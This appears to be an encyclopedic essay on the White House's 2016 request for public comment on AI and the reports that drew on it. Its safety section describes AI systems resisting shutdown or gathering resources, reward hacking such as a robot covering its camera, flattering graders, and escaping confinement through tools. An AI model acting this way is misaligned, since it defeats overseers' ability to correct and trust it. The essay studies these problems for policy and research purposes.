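# The White House's 2016 request for information on preparing for artificial intelligence

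## What the White House asked and how it used the answers

On 27 June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published a request for the public's views on artificial intelligence (AI). The request listed eleven topics, and OSTP accepted answers until 22 July. It received 161 responses and put them online in September. The government published two documents on AI in October.

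Congress set up OSTP in 1976. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal agencies coordinate their science policy. The NSTC issued both of the October documents. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), or "the Report", surveys policy questions and makes 23 recommendations. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), or "the Research Plan", covers federally funded research and sets out seven strategies.

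A request for information (RFI) is a public notice in which a US agency invites comments without proposing a rule or offering money. The agency can use all, some or none of the comments, whereas when it proposes a regulation, the law requires it to consider the comments it gets and answer the significant ones.

### The announcement of 3 May and the workshops

The request came during a period of fast progress in machine learning, which derives rules from data instead of having people write them by hand. The council's Report cites a popular image recognition contest, where the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol, one of the world's strongest players, at the board game Go.

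In a blog post on 3 May 2016, Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced White House plans for four public workshops on AI and a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Fortune (2016) described the workshops as a discussion of pros and cons, and named lost jobs and autonomous weapons among the cons. In the announcement, reproduced in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*, OSTP promised that the workshops would feed into a public report later that year. So the government had planned a report nearly eight weeks before it asked for written comments.

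The subcommittee brought together 20 departments and agencies, from the Department of Education to the Central Intelligence Agency, along with seven White House offices. Felten was one of its two chairs. According to slides from the HPC User Forum, a meeting for users of supercomputers, the subcommittee's charter dates from 6 May and gave it seven functions, including publishing a strategic plan for unclassified AI research.

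In May and again in June, OSTP spoke of four workshops. The council counts five in the Report because it includes an event at Stanford University held during an international summit on entrepreneurship.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Hosts alongside OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Computing Community Consortium |
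| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefit to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended the events in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Three of the five events had already taken place when the request appeared, and the one on safety and control was held the next day.

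### The Notice

The text of the request is the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), "the Notice" from here on. It takes up about a page of the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Felten wrote on the day that OSTP hoped to learn "how America can best prepare for the future of AI", as quoted in FedScoop's *White House seeks public input on artificial intelligence*. In plain words, the eleven topics were these:

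1. What AI means for law and governance.
2. How to use AI for the public good.
3. Safety and control.
4. Social and economic effects.
5. The basic questions about AI that most urgently need an answer and that nearly every science shares.
6. The main gaps in AI research, which someone must fill if the field is to advance and the public to benefit.
7. The scientific and technical training people will need, and the difficulty universities have in keeping their teachers while student numbers on AI courses shoot up.
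8. What the federal government, research institutes, universities and philanthropies could do to encourage research across disciplines.
9. Particular data sets for training AI systems that could speed up their development and use.
10. "Market shaping", meaning tools such as incentive prizes and Advanced Market Commitments. (An Advanced Market Commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not exist yet, if it meets set terms.) OSTP's example of a use worth speeding up was faster training for workers on low and moderate incomes.
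11. Anything else about AI research or policy that OSTP ought to consider.

The first four topics are the subjects of the four planned workshops, in the same order. In the Report, the council later described the request as seeking comment "on the topics of the workshops", which is true only of those four. Topics 5 to 9 are about research and training, and they fit OSTP's stated purpose in the Notice of recommending directions for research and determining the challenges and opportunities in the field.

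People had 25 days to respond, and OSTP would not consider responses longer than 2,000 words. Respondents did not have to cover every topic, but OSTP asked them to give the number of each one they addressed. It warned that it might post responses online unaltered and that the government would not pay anyone for preparing one.

OSTP wanted views. None of the eleven topics is a proposal that a respondent could support or oppose, and most only name a subject. The third reads, in full, "the safety and control issues for AI". OSTP did not define the phrase or give an example. A respondent could reasonably take it to mean a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian, a hacked power station, an autonomous weapon, or a future machine that its makers can no longer switch off. The council explained the phrase in the Report in October, almost twelve weeks after the comment period ended. It said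 that practitioners need justified confidence that a system is safe and controllable before they deploy it. Two answers under topic 3 may therefore address different questions, so counting them as "for" or "against" anything takes some care.

### The 161 responses

People addressed their answers to Terah Lyons, an OSTP policy adviser, and OSTP released the responses on 6 September. In the post announcing the release, Felten and Lyons (2016) wrote that the responses came from individuals, academics and researchers, non-profit organisations, and industry. They gave no figure for any of these groups.

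The total is a count of submissions, and some people sent more than one. In the published file, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), respondents 5, 6 and 7 are one person, who sent a separate entry for each of the first three topics. Respondents 12 and 13 are one student, who sent the same paragraph twice. The first 17 numbers in the file belong to 14 names, though that ratio may not hold for the rest. The total can also understate how many people are represented, because some submissions came from organisations, including the AI company DeepMind and the campaign group Human Rights Watch.

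The entries also vary widely. Respondent 1, Chris Nicholson of the software company Skymind, wrote several pages on four of the topics and labelled them by number, as OSTP had asked. Respondent 8's entire answer is "Use Clarke's three laws!", probably a mistaken reference to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Respondent 10 welcomed the machine overlords. Respondent 17 wrote from a theological seminary in Budapest, although OSTP had said in the Notice that it wanted the views of the American people. Respondent 16, a college student, used his own numbering and discussed safety and control under "Question 2". To count how many people addressed a given topic, one therefore has to read the file rather than search it for topic numbers.

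Even a perfect count of the responses would not measure public opinion, because the respondents chose themselves. A pollster picks people at random, so each member of the public has a known chance of being in the sample, and the pollster can use that chance to calculate a margin of error. For 161 people picked at random, the margin would be roughly eight percentage points either way. The people who answered OSTP had to hear about a notice in the Federal Register or a White House blog post within 25 days, and care enough to write. That favours people with a professional stake in AI and people who are excited or frightened by it. Nobody knows by how much, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Respondents could also skip topics, so one who left out safety may have thought it unimportant, had nothing expert to say, or run out of time.

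The comments are still useful. An RFI is meant to collect arguments and facts, and these are as good from one respondent as from a hundred. But phrases like "most commenters" describe only the responses received and are not evidence of what the country as a whole thinks.

### What the two documents did with them

The council refers to the request in five places in the Report.

- The cover letter gives the number of responses and the date of their release.
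- The chapter on public outreach repeats both and adds the closing date.
- The chapter on regulation has the council's claim that commenters broadly agreed in opposing wide regulation of AI. The footnote there leads to Felten and Lyons's own account of the comments and cites no individual response.
- The passage on diversity in the AI workforce has it that "many" comments discussed the subject, and that commenters wanted AI to be produced by and for diverse populations.
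- A footnote on autonomous weapons cites DeepMind and Human Rights Watch as examples of those who had raised concerns.

The cover letter and the outreach chapter record only that the consultation took place. The Report draws on the content of the comments in three other places, and only one of these, the footnote on weapons, can be traced to a particular submission. The other two use the phrases "general consensus" and "many" without giving a tally. OSTP published all the responses, including in a machine-readable version, so outsiders could check. The council does not credit any of its 23 recommendations to the comments, although one of them, for a study of the AI workforce, directly follows the passage on diversity.

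The Report also has a chapter called "Safety and Control", nearly the same words as topic 3, but the chapter does not mention the request. The council relied on what experts had said at the workshops, especially the one in Pittsburgh, and on a technical paper that several of the speakers had mentioned. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the people in charge of the drafting knew the comments well. Lyons, who received the responses, was also executive secretary of the subcommittee that wrote the Report, and Felten was its co-chair. They may have used points from the comments without citing them, though readers cannot trace any sentence in the chapter to an answer on topic 3.

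The Research Plan contains even less evidence of how the White House used the responses. Its introduction lists the request as one of five inputs, along with federal agencies, public discussions at AI meetings, a survey of agencies' research spending by the White House budget office, and published work on AI. The footnote to the request links to the blog post that launched it, not to the responses. Elsewhere, "RFI" appears once more, in the list of acronyms, and a later footnote mentions a different request, on training data, from the intelligence agencies' research arm. The plan doesn't quote any comments or name any respondents. Its cover letter, which is missing from some copies but present in the one at the National Security Archive, doesn't mention the request. The National Science and Technology Council officials who signed the letter on 13 October traced the plan to the White House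 actions of 3 May.

The dates fit that account. The subcommittee ordered the Research Plan on 15 June, twelve days before the Notice came out, and had already decided that the plan should set clear priorities, put federal money where industry was unlikely to invest, and address the supply of researchers. Comments that arrived in July could still affect the plan's contents within those limits, and with five of the eleven topics devoted to research and training, there should have been plenty to draw on. It is impossible to tell from the text whether the comments had any effect.

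OSTP had promised very little. It wrote in the Notice that dialogue from the workshops and the subcommittee's work "may feed into the development of a public report". It did not mention the written responses in that sentence.

### Later requests

The government has asked the public for comments on AI several times since. In 2018 it asked about updating the Research Plan and received fewer than 50 responses. Gil (2018) wrote one of them, *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the Washington workshop two years before. In May 2023 OSTP asked what the national priorities for AI should be. In February 2025 the government asked which policies belonged in a new AI Action Plan, and it published 10,068 responses. In April 2025 it asked about rewriting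 the Research Plan again and received 333 responses.

The February 2025 request drew thirty times as many responses as the one in April, less than three months later. Public interest in AI cannot have changed that much in that time. The February request was about policy in general and the April one was about research funding, and different people answered each. The ten thousand responses were self-selected, as the 161 responses in 2016 were, so they are no closer to a random sample.

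Unlike OSTP's 2016 request, none of these four made safety and control a separate topic. The 2023 request came closest, with a group of questions covering rights, safety and national security. The February 2025 request included safety standards in a long list of possible subjects, alongside chips, energy and export controls. Both requests about the Research Plan allowed for comments on safety research, since safety and security is one of the plan's seven strategies. Narrower requests have dealt with safety directly. In October 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, asked how to handle the risks of AI models built for chemistry and biology.

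## Safety and control of AI systems

Nate Soares, respondent 136 in the file from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote only about safety and control. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. He wrote that AI experts largely expect machines to overtake people in general reasoning one day, but disagree widely about when. He worried that such a machine would be very good at pursuing the goal its designers had programmed, and that this would not be quite the goal they had in mind.

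He took the reasoning from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook. Designers give a system an objective function, a formula that scores each outcome, and the system searches for the actions that score highest. If the outcome depends on *n* quantities and the formula includes only *k* of them, the system will often push the other *n* − *k* to extremes when that raises the score even slightly. For example, if a formula for running a farm includes the harvest but not the river, draining the river to grow one more bushel of wheat raises the score. Russell added that a capable enough system will protect its own existence and gather resources whatever its goal, because both help it finish the task.

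People who write tax codes face a mild version of this problem when taxpayers follow the rules in ways that defeat their purpose. But Soares wrote that taxpayers have some goodwill and common sense, and that they don't act at the speed of a computer.

Soares proposed research on specifying goals, on making systems pursue them reliably, and on surviving mistakes. He illustrated the last with an off switch. A system that scores nothing once it is off scores more by resisting the switch. If its designers compensate by giving it too many points for being off, it scores more by causing its own shutdown. The scoring formula has to leave the system with no incentive to do either. Soares asked policymakers to encourage this research and to use incentives to get companies and countries to cooperate, so that nobody cuts corners on safety to win a race. He advised against broad regulation.

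### Five respondents who saw it differently

DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built AlphaGo, described AI as a tool that people will design, control and direct. Its submission attributed the dangers to how people use the tool: unfair automated decisions, careless handling of private data, and weapons that choose their own targets. DeepMind asked the government to support research on fairness and transparency, avoid weakening encryption, and back a treaty against such weapons. The submission did not mention machines that resist being switched off, although a DeepMind researcher had just published a paper on that problem with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute cited the paper in its own response.

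Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was most afraid of people who would build a malevolent AI on purpose. He listed governments, criminals, doomsday cults and safety researchers who want to secure their own jobs as possible culprits. He thought a self-aware machine that rebels was probably the least likely route to disaster. He estimated that about 10,000 scientists were working to make machines more capable and about 100 were working full-time on controlling them. He wanted the field to copy computer security, where experts publish attacks so that others can build defences. He complained about funding but did not ask the government for a specific measure.

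Tim Day, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, which he said misunderstands what AI is. That is a fair reply to respondent 9, who warned of self-aware robots and mentioned the *Terminator* films, but it does not answer Soares, whose argument depends on a formula that leaves something out, not on machines being conscious. The Chamber wanted government support for research into safety and bias, better public data, and no broad regulation, with existing expert agencies taking the lead on standards.

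William Branch, an employee of the defence contractor Leidos who wrote in his own name, compared AI to a toaster with a much higher potential for harm. He wanted the law to require that a person can always turn the software off, whereas Soares considered the off switch an unsolved technical problem. Branch also wanted an independent body to vet the software, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods. Another member of the public, Brad Arnold, thought that nobody could ever control a superintelligence and said he could supply a proof on request.

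These respondents disagreed far more about what might go wrong than about what the government should do. Soares and the Chamber had almost opposite views of the danger, but both asked for safety research and no sweeping rules.

### What the council put in the Report

Experts at the workshops had told the National Science and Technology Council that concern about safety was one of the main obstacles to putting AI to practical use. In the Report's safety chapter, the council credits those experts, not the written responses. It explains the difficulty by contrasting the "closed world" of a laboratory, where designers choose what a system will encounter, with the "open world", where the system must cope with objects and situations that nobody planned for.

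Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended extensive testing, by writing a long list of bad outcomes and building a test for each. This helps with the outcomes people think of, but unanticipated ones can also occur in the open world.

For the technical detail, the council turned to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, and the council quotes all five of its problems:

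- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** It collects its reward without doing the job, for example by covering up a mess.
- **Scalable oversight.** Its owners can't check every decision. From a few checks it has to learn to throw away stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones.
- **Safe exploration.** It has to experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
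- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

Reward hacking doesn't require malice. A hypothetical cleaning robot earns one point for each minute in which its camera shows no mess. If it spends 20 minutes cleaning, with the mess in view, and the next 40 looking at a tidy room, it earns 40 points in an hour. If it covers the camera at the start, it earns 60. Training that favours higher scores will therefore favour covering the camera, which leaves the room dirty.

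The owner could inspect the room after one hour in ten, chosen at random, and deduct *P* points if it is dirty. Covering the camera would then earn 60 − *P*/10 on average, which is below 40 only if *P* is more than 200. If she checks one hour in a hundred, *P* has to exceed 2,000. She must also be able to recognise a bad result, which is easy with a floor but much harder with a long computer program. Solving reward hacking therefore depends on progress in scalable oversight.

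Several respondents had recommended the same paper in writing, including Soares, Google, and X, Google's sister company for long-shot projects. X called the five problems the right technical challenges for innovators to keep in mind. The council could have cited them.

At the end of the chapter, the council writes that engineering fields tend to start as a craft for talented amateurs, become a trade with rules of thumb, and mature into a profession with established theory. Fast-moving parts of AI were still as much art as science. In Recommendation 19, the council therefore asks AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

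The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had used almost the same name for the new discipline in its written response. It asked for research funding in the discipline and wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in settings where people can't keep up, citing high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger. Recommendation 19 includes no funding or limits and doesn't call for any government action.

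The comparison to bridges and aircraft also has a problem, because engineers in those fields learned a great deal from failures, and people can do that only if they survive to study them. Andrew Critch, who also worked at MIRI, made a related point in his own response, which is excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. He warned against building superintelligent machines by trial and error, and asked for a theory that people can apply before they switch such a machine on, even for a test.

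### The argument about superintelligence

A superintelligence would be a machine far more intelligent than any person. The council describes one way it could come about, in which each AI designs a better one until machines far surpass people. In a footnote, the council says it is far from certain that this is likely or even possible.

The council concluded that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near and medium term whether or not such fears were justified. Those policies were to tackle existing security, privacy and safety risks, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The written responses give this some support, since a respondent who shared the fears and one who doubted them had asked for much the same things.

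But the argument depends on the government having time to change course later and noticing when it needs to. It also depends on treating policies with the same name as the same. Two governments can both fund safety research, but the one that takes the fears seriously will presumably spend a lot more on it.

Waiting for warning before acting fails when a measure takes longer to prepare than the warning allows. If a treaty with inspections takes 12 years to set up and a government starts on 5 years' warning, the treaty would be ready 7 years late. To be on time, the government has to start before it knows whether fears about AI are justified, and a government that is sure they are unjustified would never start. For such measures, the right policy today depends on how seriously one takes the fears.

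The council included research, its one measure that would take a long time to produce results. Soares had made a good case for it by noting that mathematicians developed probability theory long before anyone used it to prove things about machine learning. The council left out the incentives he proposed against an AI race. Recommendation 21 asks for more international collaboration on AI research but does not mention preventing a race.

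MIRI's reply in October 2016 called the Report "very promising", singled out the proposed investment in longer-term research, and found the recommendations on General AI reasonable. It did not dispute the argument. MIRI had asked for research and no broad regulation, and the Report was in line with both. The reply also quoted a Wired interview in which President Obama said general AI was still a fairly long way off. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show it coming, perhaps over three or five decades, so that a later generation could deal with it. On that timeline, *W* is large and the argument holds.

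### The forecast and the milestones

The council defined General AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away. The Report's cover letter says General AI is "very unlikely" within 20 years, which means before late 2036.

The council's own evidence was weaker than that. It cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave General AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. It is hard to square this with "very unlikely" by 2036, unless nearly all the probability falls in the last four years. It also cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The other October document is more careful. In NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and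 Development Strategic Plan*, the Research Plan, most researchers expect General AI to take decades but there is "no general consensus". (NITRD is the program through which the government manages its unclassified AI research.)

Officials had also asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was getting close. The answers were of three kinds:

1. One system succeeds at broader and less structured tasks. An example is a robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.
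2. A single method replaces several that people had needed for different applications.
3. Researchers solve a particular technical challenge. The most common suggestion was transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

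By late 2026 AI has passed the second and third. The same language model translates between all of these languages, writes the poetry, writes software, and does mathematics.

Progress on the first kind is large but uneven. AI agents now carry out long, loosely specified jobs in software, but that work is done on a computer, so it doesn't answer the question about the housecleaning robot.

No system has yet matched people across the full range of cognitive tasks, and the 20 years are only half over, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But the council's reasons for it, that a "broad chasm" separated Narrow AI from General AI and that each narrow application needed its own methods, have turned out to be wrong.

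Three recommendations deal with watching for milestones. Under Recommendation 10, the NSTC's AI subcommittee should monitor developments, keep an up-to-date list of milestones, and report to senior officials. Under Recommendation 11, the government should watch other countries, and under Recommendation 12, industry should tell the government when milestones are likely to be reached soon. None specifies what anyone should do when a milestone is reached, although a warning has to lead to action if *W* is to be long enough.

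The monitoring also depended on the next administration renewing the subcommittee's charter, which ran only to 31 July 2017, according to the HPC User Forum slides. The council foresaw another difficulty, that competition might make companies more secretive. The leading laboratories now have stronger models than the ones they release, and outsiders learn about the unreleased models mostly when a company chooses to discuss them.

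### Strategy 4 of the Research Plan

The Research Plan's fourth strategy is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. NITRD names four sources of risk:

- **Complex and uncertain environments.** A system can meet more situations than anyone can test.
- **Emergent behaviour.** A system that keeps learning after its release may end up behaving in ways that are hard to predict.
- **Goal misspecification.** The programmed goal differs from the intended one, as with the farm and the river.
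- **Human-machine interactions.** How well the system performs depends on how people respond to it, and people vary.

NITRD took this list from a Defense Department presentation of March 2015, more than a year before the Notice. Soares would have recognised the third item. The strategy covers attackers who tamper with other people's systems, for instance by contaminating the training data, but not Yampolskiy's main fear, which was people who set out to build a harmful AI.

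Most of the research NITRD asks for under this strategy concerns the AI systems of the time. It calls for AI that can explain its results, since a doctor needs reasons for a diagnosis and the more accurate methods were harder to explain. It also calls for better ways to verify that a system meets its formal specification and to validate that it meets the user's needs. The hypothetical robot with the covered camera would meet its specification without meeting the user's needs.

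The last paragraph covers long-term safety and value alignment in two sentences. Its premise is that AI may eventually make substantial changes to its own software. That possibility is no longer remote, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. NITRD asks for four things.

The first is self-monitoring, meaning designs that check whether a system's behaviour still matches its designers' original goals. In 2026 companies rely heavily on tests before release, which can catch a bad model but are not a form of self-monitoring.

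NITRD also wanted ways to confine systems during evaluation. Confinement remains unreliable in 2026. A realistic test of an AI agent has to give it tools, such as a web browser, and each tool is a possible means of escape.

In value learning, a system infers what its users want. Companies now routinely use one form of it, training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This training has the same weakness as the cleaning robot's. It rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so an answer that flatters the grader can score higher than a correct one.

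The fourth request, still unmet in 2026, was for values that provably survive self-modification. It is the most demanding because a proof needs an exact statement of the values. A language model's values lie somewhere in the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers can't yet read them exactly.

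## Law, public services, jobs and inequality

Nate Soares and the US Chamber of Commerce both advised against broad regulation. In the Report, the National Science and Technology Council presents that advice as the "general consensus" of commenters. It adds that they found the goals and structure of existing regulations sufficient and wanted agencies to adapt those regulations where necessary. There is no tally, so readers can check the claim only by reading the responses.

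David Colleen, whose company SapientX makes conversational software, wrote that the laws on illegal uses of software and the internet are fine and already cover AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, warned that regulators who try to prevent hypothetical problems rely on overconfident predictions about the future. It also said in its filing, excerpted in Technology Liberation Front's *Mercatus Center Filing on Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that nobody can sensibly regulate AI before defining it.

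Others asked for legislation. Parham Sepehri, respondent 14 in the file that the Office of Science and Technology Policy published, called proprietary AI very dangerous for democracy and wanted a law to put the technology in the public domain. Victor Duckarmenn, respondent 20, wanted AI to be a regulated utility like water, available through public libraries at a price that a family on $20,000 a year could afford. Chris Nicholson of Skymind, respondent 1, made the narrower proposal that the government require transparency for every algorithm that filters or interprets data for the courts and the police.

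In the first 45 entries, at least six respondents ask for new legal rules (1, 14, 20, 24, 26 and 32) and two say existing rules are enough (16 and 28). Most of these entries came from individuals. Organisations may have written later, so the balance may differ further into the file. For example, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, submitted its response, *Public Interest Comment* (Hagemann, 2016), on the last possible day.

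Only three of the six wanted broad regulation, in the sense of rules for AI as a whole. Respondents 24 and 32, both academics, wanted the law to settle who is liable when a system does something wrong, and Nicholson's proposal covered only criminal justice. A government could accept the other three proposals and still oppose broad regulation. The council's second statement, that commenters thought existing regulations sufficient, is harder to defend, because someone who asks who is liable is pointing to a gap in the law. "Many commenters" would have been a safer phrase than "general consensus".

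### Starting from existing rules

Under the council's own approach to regulation, officials first work out which risks AI adds to a product and which it removes. If existing rules cover a risk, they ask whether those rules are adequate or need adapting. If a change would raise costs or slow useful innovation, they look for a cheaper version that is no less safe or fair.

Self-driving cars are the council's main example. The US already had a road safety agency that set safety standards for vehicles and could recall dangerous ones. In September 2016 the government added a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for states. It also explained how the agency could reinterpret its standards, or grant exemptions from them, for cars with unusual designs.

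The difficult part is showing that a driverless car is safe. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, its chance of covering *m* hundred million miles without a fatal accident would be e<sup>−*m*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 3. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that its cars are safer than human drivers.

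Minor crashes and near misses are much more common than deaths, so data on them would give an answer sooner. Airlines share such data, but in 2016 carmakers had no comparable system. In Recommendation 7, the council asks the Department of Transportation to work with industry on sharing more data. Since 2021, the road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities.

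Four other recommendations take the same approach. The council wanted agencies to have technical experts at senior level (Recommendation 5) and to bring in people from universities and other governments on exchange (6). It also wanted an automated air traffic system for both piloted and autonomous aircraft (8), and rules for cars and drones that evolve with the evidence (9). For example, the drone rule of August 2016 allowed flights only in daytime, within the operator's sight and not over people, but regulators planned to relax it as they gained experience. In 2021 they began to allow some flights at night and over people.

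Adapting old law can be harder than this suggests. Respondent 27, Tim Dibble, noted that courts judge a driver's split-second choice by asking what a reasonable person would have done. No person has a computer's sensors and reaction time, so he asked whether the law needs a different standard. The council's chapter on regulation did not discuss liability.

Its approach also gives no guidance on risks that no existing rules cover. It works for products that already have a regulator, such as cars and aircraft, but a general-purpose language model, which one customer uses to write software and another uses for medical advice, has no regulator of its own.

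### Decisions about individuals

Nicholson expected better algorithms to make "pre-crime units" possible, which is partly why he wanted transparency. He and the council both cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters found evidence of racial bias in the scores from a commercial tool that some judges used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

A model can be biased even if its programmer isn't. The council borrows an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to detect false names. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to flag any first name that appears only once. Suppose that one person in 2,000 in each of two ethnic groups has a particular traditional name. A group with 100,000 users will have about 50 people with its name, and a group with 2,000 users will have one. The model will flag that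 one person, even though it had no data on ethnicity.

In Recommendation 16, the council tells federal agencies to take extra care to verify with evidence that systems used for important decisions about people are effective and fair. In Recommendation 17, it asks federal agencies to review the terms of their grants to states and cities, which run most courts and police forces, so that AI bought with federal money is "sufficiently transparent" and supported by evidence. This would not affect tools that a city buys with its own money, whereas Nicholson's rule would have covered those too.

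Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that also responded, opposed compulsory disclosure. In FedScoop's *Experts*, he called making companies release all algorithms "preposterous" because it would remove their incentive to invest. The council describes an alternative that doesn't require seeing the code. Testers feed a system made-up cases that differ in a single attribute, such as sex, and compare the results. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects, though an agency can grant itself waivers.

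### Autonomous weapons

DeepMind wanted a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. Human Rights Watch (2019) had helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to push for a ban on such weapons before anyone deployed them. The council's footnote on the two organisations' comments does not mention the treaty.

The US held that any weapon, autonomous or not, must comply with humanitarian law, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and not to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. A 2012 Defense Department directive also required senior officials to approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, before development and again before use. The directive neither prohibited nor encouraged such weapons. The US approach leaves each weapon to be judged by how it performs and how commanders use it, instead of banning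 the whole class.

In Recommendation 23, the council asks the government to finish a single policy on autonomous weapons for all agencies. The Defense Department revised its directive in 2023 and kept the senior reviews, but the directive binds only that department. International talks began at the end of 2013, and Human Rights Watch blamed the US and Russia, among others, for delaying them. No treaty banning the weapons was in force in late 2026.

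### US law on AI in late 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, and federal policy on the most advanced models relies largely on voluntary commitments. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for security risks before release. California, however, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. These state laws apply to developers of general-purpose models, an area where the council's approach gave no guidance.

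### Public services and the Navy's digital tutor

On the second topic, the public good, Nicholson proposed using AI to give doctors a second opinion. An algorithm can learn from more X-rays than a doctor sees in a lifetime, and it doesn't get tired. Roger Schank, respondent 31, wanted software mentors, each specialising in one subject, so that a child in Kansas could try designing aeroplanes with expert help. Respondent 38, who signed as Bob-Rob Bob-Rob, denied that the public good exists and suggested selling the AI and giving people their money back. He also made the reasonable demand that anyone who claims to use AI for the public good explain how to measure it.

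The Report cites a study of lymph node images in which AI alone made errors in 7.5 percent of cases, a pathologist alone in 3.5 percent, and the two together in 0.5 percent. This supports Nicholson's idea of a second opinion, at least for that task. The council also mentions traffic systems that cut waiting times and emissions by up to 25 percent in some places, and satellite images that help researchers find poor areas. In Recommendation 1, it encourages institutions to look for similar uses and suggests that organisations working on social problems team up with AI researchers.

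The council's most detailed example is a digital tutor for the Navy. DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, wanted new recruits to become technical experts in months instead of years. It sponsored software that imitates how an expert teaches a novice. Recruits who used it to train as computer system administrators often did better than Navy experts with seven to ten years of experience, in written tests and in solving real problems.

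Pilot projects then suggested that workers who completed a course with the tutor were more likely to get a well-paid technology job. Their pay also appeared to rise much more than it did for people in existing training programmes. But people who finish a demanding course may be more able or determined than those who don't, and might have found better jobs anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by offering the course to randomly chosen applicants and comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't. The council wanted independent trials of this kind. It also acknowledged that digital tutors were expensive and that nobody had a repeatable method for making good ones.

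The Labor Department would be the natural place to develop a tutor for workers without a degree, but its research budget was $14 million a year, while the National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion.

In Recommendation 3, the council asks the government to improve key agencies' ability to use AI, for example by setting up organisations modelled on DARPA. It cites an existing proposal for one in education, ARPA-ED. Congress never created ARPA-ED, but in 2022 it created an equivalent for health, a field that already had ample research funding, with an initial $1 billion. The government has made more progress on Recommendation 4, which calls for a network of AI practitioners across government. Agencies now have chief AI officers, who meet in a council of their own.

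Language models have made conversational tutoring cheap, which removes one of the obstacles that existed in 2016. A trial is still needed to find out whether a particular tutor raises workers' pay.

### Jobs in the responses

Respondent 15, who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver", warned that AI research would automate one of the most common jobs in the country and push unemployment above its level in the 2008 crisis. Nicholson shared this fear, counting 3.5 million truckers and more than 5 million jobs that depend on trucking. He expected the government to respond inadequately and wanted it to explore a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or Danish "flexicurity", which combines easy hiring and firing with generous support for people between jobs.

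IBM was optimistic. According to WRAL TechWire, its researchers described AI as a partnership between people and machines that raises productivity. FedScoop quotes the company's belief that "new companies, new jobs and entirely new markets" would follow. Richard Brouse, an IBM pensioner and respondent 40, disagreed. He thought a basic income was necessary and proposed funding it with modest taxes on business revenue and personal income.

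Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, thought the main problem was who would get the money. He wrote that if a company like Uber replaced its drivers with a driverless fleet, the profits of an entire industry could go to one firm or person. IBM's optimism doesn't resolve this concern, because new markets can make a country richer while most of the gain goes to a few owners.

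The council accepted that AI could eliminate some low- and medium-skill jobs or lower their wages, and that policy would probably have to ensure that people shared the benefits. It left the subject to a separate White House working group, which it thought better placed to address the economics. Recommendation 15 asked for a follow-up report by the end of the year.

### The December 2016 report

The Executive Office of the President published the follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, on 20 December 2016, a month before the administration left office. It gives two estimates of the share of jobs at risk over the next decade or two, 47 percent and 9 percent.

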